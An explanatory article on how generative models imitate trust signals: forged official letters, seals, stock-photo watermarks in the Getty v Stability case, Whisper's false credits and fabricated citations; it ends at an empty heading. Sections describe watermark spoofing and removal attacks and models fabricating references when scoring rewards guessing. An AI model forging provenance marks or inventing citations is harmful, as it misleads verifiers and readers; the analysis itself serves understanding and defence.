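# How generative models imitate watermarks, signatures, citations and credentials

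## What makes a mark of authenticity trustworthy

A trust signal is any mark that people or machines take as evidence of where something came from or who vouches for it. Examples include agency watermarks on photographs, references in scholarly articles, official seals, licence numbers and digital signatures. Each involves an issuer, the person or body the mark represents (such as a ministry, journal, licensing board or AI company), and a verifier, the person or program that decides whether to accept it. Generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, sound and video, can now reproduce many of these marks, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a user wants a forgery. How much harm this causes depends on the mark. For example, a model that can draw a flawless ministry seal still cannot produce that ministry's digital signature.

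On 1 December 2025, people on Facebook and X began sharing a photograph of a letter in which the Indian government appeared to ask Pakistan to hand over its jailed former prime minister, Imran Khan. The letter was stamped "TOP SECRET" and had the State Emblem of India at the top. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking outlet, examined the image closely and found that parts of the emblem were smudged and the type changed size partway through. The bottom corner held only the words "Joint Secretary", where a reader would expect a name, a signature and perhaps a stamp. Google's detector then found SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google places in the output of its AI models. Yet the Indian outlet Bharat Express thought the letter was convincing at first glance because of its "official-looking seals" and diplomatic formatting. Both accounts can be right, because most people who see such a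 letter on a phone only glance at it.

A seal counted as evidence because few people outside the issuer's office could make a good one. It is ink in a certain shape, with no physical connection to the truth of the words beneath it. But a forger needed a die or a printing plate, the skill to cut it, and some willingness to risk prison, so a reader who saw a good seal could infer something about the history of the page. If a good seal becomes easy to forge, readers can no longer make that inference, even though the seal looks the same.

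People still infer authenticity from official marks, sometimes at great cost. The Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025), an order in a case the court opened on its own motion, records the complaint of an elderly couple who transferred 10.55 million rupees to callers posing as investigators and judicial officials. The callers showed them forged Supreme Court orders over WhatsApp and video. The papers included a freeze order with a reference number, an arrest order with an enforcement officer's stamp and a court stamp, and a surveillance order with forged judges' signatures. The court's order does not mention AI, and a patient person with ordinary software could have made all the forgeries. The callers also threatened arrest, so the stamps alone may not explain the transfer.

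### How a model learns to draw a seal

A generative model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a program gives the model part of an example and scores its prediction of the rest, such as the next word of a text or the clean picture underneath added noise. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that a similar prediction would score a little better. Over billions of examples, the numbers come to encode whatever recurs. Letters from ministries tend to have an emblem at the top, a reference number near it and a signature towards the bottom, so a model trained on enough of them puts those things in those places.

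This procedure treats an emblem like any other part of the picture, such as a shadow or a staple, and the score does not depend on whether a ministry authorised the letter. Image models have reproduced the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images for the same reason. The procedure also rewards a rough likeness well before an exact one. That may be why the emblem on the Khan letter was in the right place but missing some of its detail, though this is a guess about one image. Relying on such flaws would be unwise, since newer models make fewer of them.

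### What a copier needs

Marks differ in what someone must have in order to copy them, and on that basis they fall into four kinds.

A *surface mark* is one that the verifier judges by appearance alone: a logo, a seal, a letterhead, the format of a reference. A forger needs only examples to copy, and every genuine letter provides one. The only protection comes from details that outsiders get wrong. *Presidency identifies forged letterhead error in fake agency scandal* (Dada, 2026) reports that an aide to Nigeria's president identified a forged appointment letter because its letterhead included a telephone number, which genuine State House letterhead does not. The aide added that the letter purported to come from the Chief of Staff's office, which does not issue appointments. Both details are now public, so the next forger can leave out the number and choose the right office.

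A *hidden watermark* is a signal that people do not notice but a detector can read, usually with a secret key. In text, for example, the key can split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, with a new split at each step. The generator chooses favoured words slightly more often, and a detector that holds the key counts them. A handful proves nothing, but a surplus over several hundred words is unlikely to be chance. To copy such a mark, someone needs either the secret rule or a marked sample. Needing a sample is little protection, because anyone who can use a public AI service can collect its output. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes forgery from a single watermarked image, with no access to the system that placed the watermark.

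A *digital signature*, despite the name, is not a picture of a signature. It is a value that the issuer computes from a file with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, file)

Verify(public key, file, s) = yes or no

The signer calculates a digital signature from the file and a private key, so a signature copied from one document fails the check on any other, and changing a single character of a signed document makes the check fail too. A seal, by contrast, looks the same on every letter, so one good copy works for all of them. A model trained on a million signed files could produce a string of characters that looks just like a signature, but the check would reject it, because a valid signature requires the private key, which nobody can feasibly work out from the public one. Attackers therefore try to steal the key or get its holder to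 sign something false, and a signature does not protect against either. C2PA manifests, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, use digital signatures.

A *registry entry* is a line in the issuer's own records, and a registry check means looking the claim up there instead of judging how the document looks. To get past the check, a copier needs access to the records or to someone who answers for them. CyberPeace's *Viral letter allegedly issued by PMO on reservation is fake, AI-generated document* (2026) applies this check to a letter about India's reservation system that bore what looked like Prime Minister Narendra Modi's signature in both Hindi and English. The researchers searched the Prime Minister's Office website, its X account and its press releases for the letter's date and did not find the letter. They also ran two AI detectors, which put the chance of AI generation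 at 93% and 98%. How much an empty search proves depends on how complete the records are. A public appeal to citizens ought to appear among an office's announcements, but a top-secret letter would not, so a search of public records could not establish whether the Khan letter was authentic.

Some registry checks fail because the verifier asks the wrong person. Congress Heights on the Rise's *Tisha Lee, 38, Pleads Guilty in Fraud Using Fake Government Job Offers* describes a contract worker at the US Government Publishing Office who sent false job offers on agency letterhead, at least ten times, to people who wanted to rent apartments. When the apartment managers wrote to her to check, she confirmed the offers. She had no authority to issue or verify employment offers, but her government email account was enough to make the managers believe they were consulting the agency's records. A call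 to the personnel office, on a number found independently of the letter, would have reached someone other than the forger.

The kind of mark a document carries depends partly on how readers check it. A reference number is a registry entry for a reader who looks it up, but only a surface mark for one who just notices that it looks official. A digital signature also becomes only a surface mark when people trust a "verified" badge without running the check.

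### What a seal is worth in numbers

A mark's value as evidence comes from comparing two frequencies: how often genuine documents carry it, and how often fakes do. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio,

P(mark | genuine) / P(mark | fake)

where the vertical bar means "given that the document is". Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a verdict. Take the odds that a document is genuine before anyone looks for the mark, multiply by the likelihood ratio, and the product is the odds after finding it.

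Suppose that 10% of the documents reaching an office are fake, and that 99% of the genuine ones carry a seal, with the rest missing it because a clerk forgot. Before anyone checks for a seal, the odds that a document is genuine are 9 to 1. If only 2% of fakes carry a passable seal, a genuine document is 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5 times as likely as a fake to have one. A seal then raises the odds to about 446 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If forgery becomes easy and 95% of fakes carry the seal, the ratio drops to 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04, and a sealed document is genuine with probability 90.4%, barely above the 90% the office could assume without checking. The counts for a batch of 1,000 documents, with a middle case added, are as follows.

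| Share of fakes with a seal | Genuine and sealed | Fake and sealed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a sealed document is genuine | Chance that an unsealed document is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 891 | 2 | 49.5 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 891 | 50 | 1.98 | 94.7% | 15.3% |
| 95% | 891 | 95 | 1.04 | 90.4% | 64.3% |

The genuine documents are the same in every row, and the issuer has done nothing differently. Its seal has lost almost all its value because other people can imitate it. The last column shows that even in the bottom row, a missing seal raises the chance of a fake from 10% to about 36%. An office that keeps requiring seals will therefore still catch careless forgers, but it would be wrong to take the presence of a seal as strong evidence that a document is genuine.

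Easier forgery may also lead to more forgery, which lowers the odds that a document is genuine before anyone checks its seal. If half of all documents are fake and 95% of the fakes carry the seal, a sealed document has a 51% chance of being genuine. With the old, hard-to-copy seal and the same share of fakes, the chance would be 98%.

A letterhead, a seal and a signature together are stronger evidence than any one of them if fakes acquire them independently. Suppose genuine documents always carry all three marks and 10% of fakes carry each. If the marks are independent, only one fake in a thousand has the full set, so the set is 1,000 times as likely to appear on a genuine document as on a fake. But if the same 10% of fakes carry all three, the set is only 10 times as likely to appear on a genuine document, which is no better than the seal alone. The second assumption is probably nearer the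 truth for surface marks, because an image model that has learned what official letters look like produces the whole page at once. Adding another stamp to the form will therefore not help much, but a registry check might, because skill at drawing letterheads gives no access to the records.

### Why cost keeps a signal honest

The arithmetic does not explain why fakes would ever lack the mark. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard answer in 1973 with a model of hiring. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see schooling. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1, while an amount of schooling *y* costs the unproductive worker *y* and the productive one *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling and 1 to everybody else, so reaching *y*\* raises either worker's pay by 1. The unproductive worker stays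 away if *y*\* is more than 1, and the productive worker enrols if *y*\*/2 is less than 1, or *y*\* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants, even if the schooling teaches them nothing.

Put generally, a signal separates the two types only if it costs the wrong type more than the wrong type gains by it, while remaining worth the price for the right type. If *B* is the gain from acceptance,

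cost to the genuine < *B* < cost to the faker

Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium. When the faker's cost falls below *B*, everyone sends the signal, so the verifier can't use it to tell genuine senders from fakers and has only the base rate to go on. The bottom row of the table is very close to this case, and economists have looked for the same effect in job applications written with AI.

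Forgers are deterred by the expense of making a mark and the expected punishment for using it. AI mainly reduces the expense. Sexton (2026), in *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*, reports attorney Peter Idziak's warning that a convincing bank statement now takes seconds to make. This is one lawyer's judgement, not a measurement, but an example shows what would follow if he is right. If a forged document would bring in $5,000 and a passable one costs $6,000 in plates and skilled labour, the forgery doesn't pay even if the police never catch anyone. If making it costs nothing, only punishment can deter the forger, and a penalty the forger would count as a $250,000 loss deters only if the chance of incurring it is above 2%. The chance may be well below that for an anonymous forger in another country.

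The penalties can be heavy. US prosecutors have charged a Florida man with fraudulent use of a government seal, an offence under Title 18 of the federal code, according to Used Car News' *Man Fakes DOJ Identification Against Automaker*. They allege that he posed as a federal prosecutor when he wrote to a car company under a Justice Department seal and letterhead. News 12 reports that he wanted the company to repair his credit history after a dispute over an unpaid lease. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, which seems far out of proportion to what he stood to gain. If the allegation is true, he either did not know the penalty or did not expect to face it.

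*B*, the forger's gain, also varies. A seal that is too much trouble to forge for a parking permit may be worth forging for 10.55 million rupees. The more readily verifiers accept a mark, the more a forger can gain from it. Digital signatures largely avoid this problem because the holder of a private key can sign with almost no effort, while an outsider without the key cannot feasibly sign at all. In Spence's example, by contrast, even the honest worker has to pay for years of schooling.

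### Accident, forgery and removal

A model can produce a false mark without anyone intending it. This happens through regurgitation, the unprompted reproduction of a pattern, such as a watermark, that recurred in the model's training data. Deliberate forgery draws on the same learned pattern, but a person chooses the mark, discards the bad attempts and touches up the rest. Tests on casual imitations can therefore understate the risk of forgery. If inspectors catch 90% of a model's casual imitations, a forger who makes ten independent attempts and can tell good ones from bad has a 65% chance of getting at least one that would pass. Both regurgitation and forgery can lead to false attribution, where a verifier concludes that content came from a source that did not make it.

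Hidden watermarks can be forged or removed, and the two attacks undermine different inferences. Forgery, also called spoofing, means making content carry a mark that its issuer never gave it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, defines removal as altering an image so that the check misses the watermark or recovers the wrong information from it. Suppose a detector finds the mark on 99% of the images from one company's model and on 0.1% of all others. A detection then has a likelihood ratio of 990 for the claim that the model made the image. If people strip the mark from half of the model's images, the ratio falls only to 495, so a detection is still strong evidence. But failing to find the mark becomes less informative, because about half of the model's images now go undetected. If forgers instead add the mark to other images until 10% of them carry it,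 the ratio falls to 9.9, and a detection is much weaker evidence.

If the maker of the Khan letter had removed its SynthID watermark, Google's detector would have found nothing, and the fact-checkers would have had only the smudged emblem and the odd spacing as evidence. The same detector would have given them a reason to call a genuine letter fake if someone had spoofed the watermark onto a photograph of it.

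## Stock-photo watermarks and artists' signatures in generated media

Stock-photo agencies print their names across the preview pictures on their websites and supply a clean copy only to customers who buy a licence. Getty Images uses a translucent grey banner with its name on it and, on photographs, the photographer's name underneath. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI helped launch the image generator Stable Diffusion, and by the end of the month people were posting generated pictures with agency watermarks they had not asked for.

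Getty sued Stability AI, and the High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), is an unusually full record of how one family of models came to copy a watermark by accident. Written by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, it runs to about 200 pages and draws on expert evidence, experiments by both sides and Stability's internal chats.

### Why a model draws a mark nobody asked for

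Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained to recover clean pictures from versions with added noise, using each picture's caption as a guide. When the noise is heavy, nothing in the picture shows whether the original had a watermark, so the restoration with the best average score is a compromise between a picture with a watermark and one without.

Take one pixel that a watermark would brighten by *m*, and suppose that a fraction *p* of the pictures with similar captions have the watermark there. If the network brightens the pixel by *g*, the average squared error is

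p(m − g)² + (1 − p)g²

which is smallest when *g* = *pm*. Leaving the watermark out (*g* = 0) costs *pm*², while the best guess costs *p*(1 − *p*)*m*². A faint ghost of the mark therefore saves *p*²*m*². If half the pictures have the mark, the ghost halves the error at that pixel, but if only 1% do, it saves just 1%.

Position matters for the same reason. An agency that scattered its watermark evenly over ten separate places would leave only *p*/10 in each, and the total saving would be a tenth as large. Getty's banner tends to sit in the same part of the frame, which makes it easy to learn. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so this is a simplification, but the logic carries over.)

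A faint trace of a watermark can become a clear one as the model generates a picture. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each working on the output of the last. If the noise happens to be slightly brighter where the watermark usually goes, the next step treats that brightness as a half-visible watermark and restores it, as the network learned to do in training. Otherwise, the picture stays clean. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would draw the watermark as often as it appeared in training images with captions like the prompt. In an internal Stability chat in February 2023, Tim Dockhorn said of a model in training that kept producing clear watermarks: "It's in half of the data so I think that's expected".

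A model is much more likely to add a watermark when the prompt contains words that often appeared in the captions of watermarked training pictures. Suppose one training picture in a thousand has an agency's mark, but 30% of the pictures with "news photo" in the caption do. A perfectly trained model would then mark 0.1% of pictures overall and 30% of the pictures that people request with that phrase. The real shares are unknown, but evidence at the trial identified two phrases with this effect. "News photo" tended to produce the Getty banner, and "vector art", a style of illustration built from geometric lines and curves, tended to produce the watermark of iStock, an agency that Getty owns. In October 2022 a user told Getty about a prompt that produced the iStock mark on well over half of the results.

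### Why the mark comes out misspelt

The clearest Getty watermark shown to have been generated by an ordinary user spelled "images" as "imaiges". Another had an "m" with three arches. The technical experts, Professor Hany Farid for Getty and Professor Thomas Brox for Stability, agreed on most of the explanation. If the training data had contained many copies of one watermarked picture, the model would have memorised the whole picture. To draw the banner on a new scene, it probably had to be trained on many different pictures with the banner and different captions.

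A Getty banner across a generated image of a Japanese temple garden is good evidence that the training data contained many Getty previews, but it does not show that the model copied a particular photograph of a temple garden. It is less clear how many previews the training data must contain before a model reproduces the watermark. The experts cited earlier research in which models memorised whole pictures that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data, but they would not say whether the same range applied to watermarks.

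The misspelling probably results from how the model's output is scored in training. Nothing in the procedure checks spelling, and an extra letter of the right height, weight and colour adds very little to the error. The agency's name on the Getty banner is the same on every preview, and the models got it nearly right. The photographer's name, on the banner's other line, changes from one preview to the next, and the models replaced it with what Stability called "a consistent fudge". This would be expected if the network had learned that a short line of lettering belongs there, but no single name had recurred often enough to be worth learning.

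Signatures on paintings usually sit in a bottom corner, but they spell thousands of different names. In late 2022, users of Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into painted portraits, noticed scrawls in the corners that looked like signatures. Some artists took them for the remains of a real person's signature. An illegible scrawl is more likely to be a blend of many signatures, though a prompt that names a painter whose work is widely reproduced could plausibly produce something close to that painter's own.

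The iStock marks in the trial were cleaner than the Getty ones, possibly because a shorter word leaves less room for error. It may also have helped that, on at least one picture, the word repeated in a pattern across a simple illustration. Neither expert tested these explanations.

### What the experiments could show

By closing speeches, Getty had dropped its main copyright claims. It had no evidence that Stability trained the models in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the allegedly copied pictures. The trade mark claim survived. For each version of the model, Getty had to prove that at least one person in the UK had probably generated a watermark, which Stability disputed.

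Farid and Getty's solicitors tried four kinds of prompt: captions copied from Getty's website; the same captions reworded by ChatGPT; prompts imitating the agency's house style, with names, dates and venues in the usual order; and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". Getty relied on 95 marked images from the five versions up to v2.1. The two later versions, XL and v1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts.

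Brox called the exercise an "adversarial attack", though he didn't mean this as criticism. He accepted that it proved some prompts produce the watermark, and both experts agreed that it probably overstated how often watermarks appear in general. The dispute was over whether real people write prompts like these. Getty presented figures from its own AI image service, where 690 of 470,000 prompts shared five or more words with a Getty caption. A random sample of 10,000 Stable Diffusion prompts contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which the judge thought too trite to show copying. Getty's own witness accepted that the two groups of users behave differently. The judge therefore set aside the images whose prompts relied on Getty's captions or their style, which were most of the 95, and kept those from short prompts because real users had written similar ones.

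Stability instead took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection, generated 4,000 images with each of four versions of its model, and found no watermarks. Both experts thought the prompts came disproportionately from artists, who seldom ask for news photographs, and Brox agreed that the test probably understated the problem.

The test was also too small to rule out a large number of watermarked images. If a model put a watermark on one image in 10,000, a test of 4,000 independent images would miss it about two times in three. By Getty's figures, users of DreamStudio, Stability's image-generation website, had made 170 million images by October 2022. At that rate, 17,000 of them would have had a watermark.

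Stability held better evidence, more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated. Its solicitors said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storage would be "incredibly expensive", and Getty did not press for them. The judge pointed out that Getty could have asked for a sample. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, a random sample of about 30,000 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one. Nobody took a sample, and the High Court of Justice could make no finding on how common the watermarks were.

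### What the court found for each version

With the experiments mostly set aside, the case depended on pictures and complaints from ordinary users. None could be shown to come from the UK, but the judge saw no reason to think that the models behaved differently there. Stability conceded that the incidence of watermarks was "non-trivial" for the v1 models. The judge made the following findings.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Marked images from Getty's watermark tests | A UK user probably met a Getty mark | A UK user probably met an iStock mark | Infringement |
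|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 to v1.4 (August 2022) | 57 | Proved | Proved | iStock mark |
| v2.0 and v2.1 (from November 2022) | 38 | Proved | Not proved | Getty mark |
| XL (mid-2023) and v1.6 (November 2023) | 0 | Not proved | Not proved | None |

For XL and v1.6, Getty had only four watermarked images from a separate set of experiments, all made with its own captions or close variants. Its staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter for examples from these versions and found none. Getty argued that the lack of complaints meant little because users throw spoiled pictures away without telling anyone. Users do throw them away, but users of the earlier versions did too, and they still posted about the watermarks on Reddit. The judge's inference from the lack of posts about the later versions therefore seems fair.

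The last column of the table depends on spelling. Under UK law, a sign identical to a registered trade mark infringes it without proof of confusion if it is used for identical goods or services. A sign that is only similar infringes if it is likely to confuse the public. The iStock marks were clean enough to count as identical, but "Imaiges" was only similar, so Getty had to prove confusion, and did. A much better Getty watermark, on a generated picture of Barack Obama, differed from the real name only by a stray apostrophe and a missing space. The judge would have called it identical, but she excluded it because a pasted caption had produced it. Getty won nothing for its own mark on the v1 models because it had not argued from any suitable image at trial. It put forward 17 more images after seeing the draft judgment, but the judge said this was far too late.

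### What people took the watermark to mean

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home probably knows that the watermark is a by-product of training. The judge thought many such users might still conclude that Getty had licensed its pictures to Stability. Less technical users of DreamStudio might believe the image came from Getty. Both beliefs are false attributions, one about the model's training and the other about the image.

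The judge had little evidence of actual confusion. It came mainly from the user who had reported the iStock marks in October 2022 and asked Getty, "are these images legal to use in my projects?" When told that the companies had no connection, he replied that he had "kind of assumed as much". Stability said this showed he was never confused, but the judge disagreed because he had been unsure enough to ask. English trade mark law lets judges rely partly on their own impression of how an average consumer would react, so one ambiguous exchange can be enough to support the finding, but the finding doesn't show how often people were misled.

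Getty's broader complaint was that its watermark assures the public that a photograph is genuine, and that synthetic pictures carrying the mark would weaken that assurance. The claim failed because the judge had no evidence that anyone had used these models to spread deepfakes under Getty's name, no way to count the convincing marks, and no sign that Getty's customers had changed their behaviour. Users mostly discarded the marked pictures, so those pictures did little to affect anyone else's trust in the watermark.

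### Who is responsible for an accidental mark

Stability argued that users generate the pictures. It compared itself to Google, which does not itself use a trade mark when it lets advertisers bid on it as a keyword, and to Amazon, which had only stored another seller's perfume. Its barrister submitted that the user was completely in control, but accepted that this was an overstatement when the judge questioned it. Farid had answered the argument in his testimony, saying that a model never trained on pictures of dogs will not produce one, however often a user asks.

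The judge sided with Getty. Stability had chosen the training data for v2.0 and later versions, and could have filtered out the watermarked pictures. It had also offered the v1 models through its own services. Stability itself argued that no user wants a watermark, which made it hard to claim that users were responsible for producing one. Under its terms of service, users were "solely responsible" for what they generated, but Stability still controlled the training data.

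Stability was not liable for copies of the v1 models that people downloaded from the web pages of a group of academics at LMU Munich, who had published them there. The judge's reasoning depends heavily on the watermark being unwanted. She accepted that a user who set out to obtain a pornographic image would not read a stray watermark on it as a message from the company. A person who deliberately forged a Getty banner would be in a similar position, and the judgment offers little guidance on who should be responsible for the forgery.

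The watermark rulings look settled for now. Popple and Acton (2026) report that in December 2025 the trial judge refused Stability permission to appeal them but allowed Getty to appeal on a remaining copyright question, whether the model itself counts as an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* adds that the judge stated in the order that she had not ruled on the copyright claims Getty withdrew. The copyright appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

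### Whether filtering the training data works

One remedy is to remove watermarked pictures before training. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a huge public list of web images and their captions. For v1.2, the developers used another program to estimate the probability that each picture had a watermark, and kept only pictures that scored below 0.5. Getty still generated 19 watermarked images with v1.2. The developers had built v1.2 by continuing to train v1.1, which seems to have been trained without such a filter, so the model may already have learned the watermarks. The filter also missed some pictures, and the experts agreed that even the best filter would.

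A filter that catches most watermarked images could still leave enough for a model to learn the watermark. Suppose a training set holds a million previews from one agency and the filter catches 95% of them. The 50,000 that remain are far more than the 200 to 3,000 copies that were enough for models to reproduce whole pictures in the research the experts cited. To leave fewer than 3,000, the filter would have to catch more than 99.7%. The threshold for a watermark may be quite different.

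After the filtering for v2.0, Getty could no longer produce any iStock marks, but its own banner kept appearing. By March 2023 the team working on XL was treating watermarks as a reason to delay the launch. One member wrote that an early version drew a mark "every other generation" but that he had not seen any from its successor. On the same day, another member was still seeing them constantly. Someone suggested that the remaining Getty marks came from pictures people had copied to Pinterest, in which case blocking Getty's own website would not have been enough. The team trained a better watermark detector and cleaned the data again. For a while the model also added unexplained furniture to its pictures, and one colleague suspected that a component they called the "watermark killer" was the cause.

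After Stable Diffusion XL was released, the watermarks almost disappeared. Better filtering is the most likely cause, as the judge inferred, but XL also differed from earlier models in other ways, and nobody trained it with and without the filter to compare. The trial also provides little evidence about current systems, because Getty made no allegations about Stability's later models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5.

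Users tried to prevent watermarks themselves, with mixed success. Many tools accept a "negative prompt", a list of things to avoid in the picture. One Reddit user found that adding "watermark" to it usually worked, but another was still getting "awful lots of watermarks" after doing the same.

A model that draws no watermarks may still have trained on an agency's photographs, because a filter for visible watermarks misses any copy whose watermark someone has cropped or edited out. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (2023) reports that a diffusion model can also reproduce hidden watermarks, which could help an owner find out whether their photographs were used.

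### Video, music and speech

Video models also reproduced watermarks. In 2021 researchers at Oxford released WebVid, a collection of captioned clips that later grew to about ten million. The clips were previews from the stock agency Shutterstock, and nearly all had its name across the picture, so *p* in the arithmetic above was close to 1. In 2023 Alibaba's ModelScope project published a text-to-video model whose training data included WebVid. The model became known for generating clips with a legible Shutterstock watermark.

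Discarding the watermarked clips would have removed almost the whole collection. Yuwei Guo and colleagues avoided this in *AnimateDiff* (2023). They first trained a small add-on network on still frames, so that it learned the watermarks and other visual flaws. They then trained the part of the model that handles motion with the add-on in place, and removed the add-on before generating anything.

The nearest equivalent in music is the producer tag, a spoken name or catchphrase at the start of a track. When the major record companies sued the music generator Suno in 2024, they alleged that some of its songs contained recognisable tags. If accurate, this shows that the model can produce a tag. But the companies chose the prompts, so, as with Getty's pasted captions, the evidence doesn't show how often an ordinary user would hear one.

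Speech recognition models can add false credits when nobody is speaking. OpenAI's Whisper, trained on recordings and transcripts from the web, sometimes transcribes silence as "thanks for watching" or a line crediting the subtitles to the volunteers of Amara.org. Subtitle files often end with such a line while the soundtrack has only music or silence, so silence probably triggers the credit much as "news photo" triggers the Getty banner. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found that about 1% of the transcriptions it examined contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken, though most of these were not credits. Whisper builds its output from a fixed set of words and word fragments, so its false credits are usually spelt correctly, without the garbling that showed many of the Getty banners to be fake.

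## Fabricated citations

A fabricated reference, like Whisper's false credits, is usually spelt correctly. The authors, title and journal look right, but the publication does not exist, so most fabrications fail a registry check.

### One reference, field by field

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked 9,012 references in 50 survey papers about language models and judged 13 to be fabricated. One of the 13 cites a nonexistent paper about REPE, a real method for helping software understand speech in several languages.

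| Field | Fabricated reference | Real record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou | Typical surnames for the field; only Chen matches |
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", plus a long subtitle | Real method, but no paper has this title |
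| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers | Real conference, but the wrong one |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | Correct |
| Identifier | A DOI in the conference archive's usual form | A different DOI | Correct prefix, wrong number |

ACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing. A DOI is a permanent code registered for one publication, and its prefix shows who registered it. A specialist skimming the list would recognise the method, the conference and the prefix, and probably move on.

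Other fabrications also pass part of a registry check. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a reference in a computing education paper that had the correct title, venue and DOI of a real article but credited it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent researchers who did not write it. Anyone who followed the DOI would find the expected title and would have to compare the authors to notice anything wrong. Of the 30 fabricated references the team confirmed, 13 matched no publication. The other 17 had real titles, but some or all of the listed authors were false.

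### Why the format comes before the facts

A model's training data contains the layout of a reference millions of times, but it may contain the author list of a minor paper only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how this can lead to false statements. Anyone can use a generative model to classify statements as true or false, by accepting as true those to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold. If this method often misclassifies statements, the model must also generate false ones, at roughly twice the misclassification rate or more.

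The result is most concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let *sr* be the singleton rate, the share of *N* training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday) and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Ordinary training keeps δ small. If *N* is 100 million and *sr* is 20%, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so a model with δ near zero would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

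Singletons matter because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a sample concern something that appears only once, about a fifth of the next examples will probably concern something that hasn't appeared yet. A model asked about something it hasn't seen can only guess or decline to answer.

An author list, like a birthday, is hard to guess, since a paper's topic doesn't determine who wrote it. A title is easier because it partly follows from the topic. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, used invented article titles as its first example of hallucination.

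Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report evidence consistent with this in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They had nine open models produce 108,000 references on computer science topics without a search tool. When the most accurate model produced five references at a time, it got the title right in 46% of them, the year in 43% and the authors in only 16%. Every field was right in 10.5%. Switching between eight citation styles made no measurable difference, as one would expect if the models had mastered every format equally well. Author lists are harder to get right partly because they contain several names. A model with an independent 60% chance of getting each name right would get a list of four right only 13% of the time. The models in the experiment were small and are already old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

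A model can still avoid fabrication by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this answer by tuning models to do well on tests that give it no credit. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave it none. On a one-point question in such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering and should decline.

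For this to work, a model needs some internal sign that it is guessing. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activity and could often detect a false citation field. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on one field was nearly useless on the others, so a model might have a signal for an invented author but not for an invented year. The result makes the remedy plausible but doesn't show that new scoring rules would be enough.

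### What search tools have changed

A model with a search tool can copy an author list from a web page instead of reconstructing it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews several systems that look references up in scholarly databases and reports that they consistently reduce both fabrications and errors in individual fields. But these systems do not eliminate errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include both invented cases and false claims about real ones.

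Search tools have not stopped the rise in published fabrications, at least up to the summer of 2025. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that non-existent references in scholarly papers increased fastest from mid-2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. They suggest that this may be due to the spread of AI search and research assistants that assemble reference lists automatically. Fakes could increase even if these tools made each reference less likely to be fabricated. If search made fabrication ten times rarer but people took twenty times as many references from models, the number of fakes would still double.

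Fabricated papers can also appear in search results. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024, that other papers cite. Google Scholar builds some entries from the reference lists of other papers, so if enough careless authors cite a fake paper, it can appear in the index that later authors search.

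Perhaps the most common remaining problem is a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues think this happens more often than outright invention and is harder to detect, and looking up titles and authors wouldn't reveal it.

### How many there are

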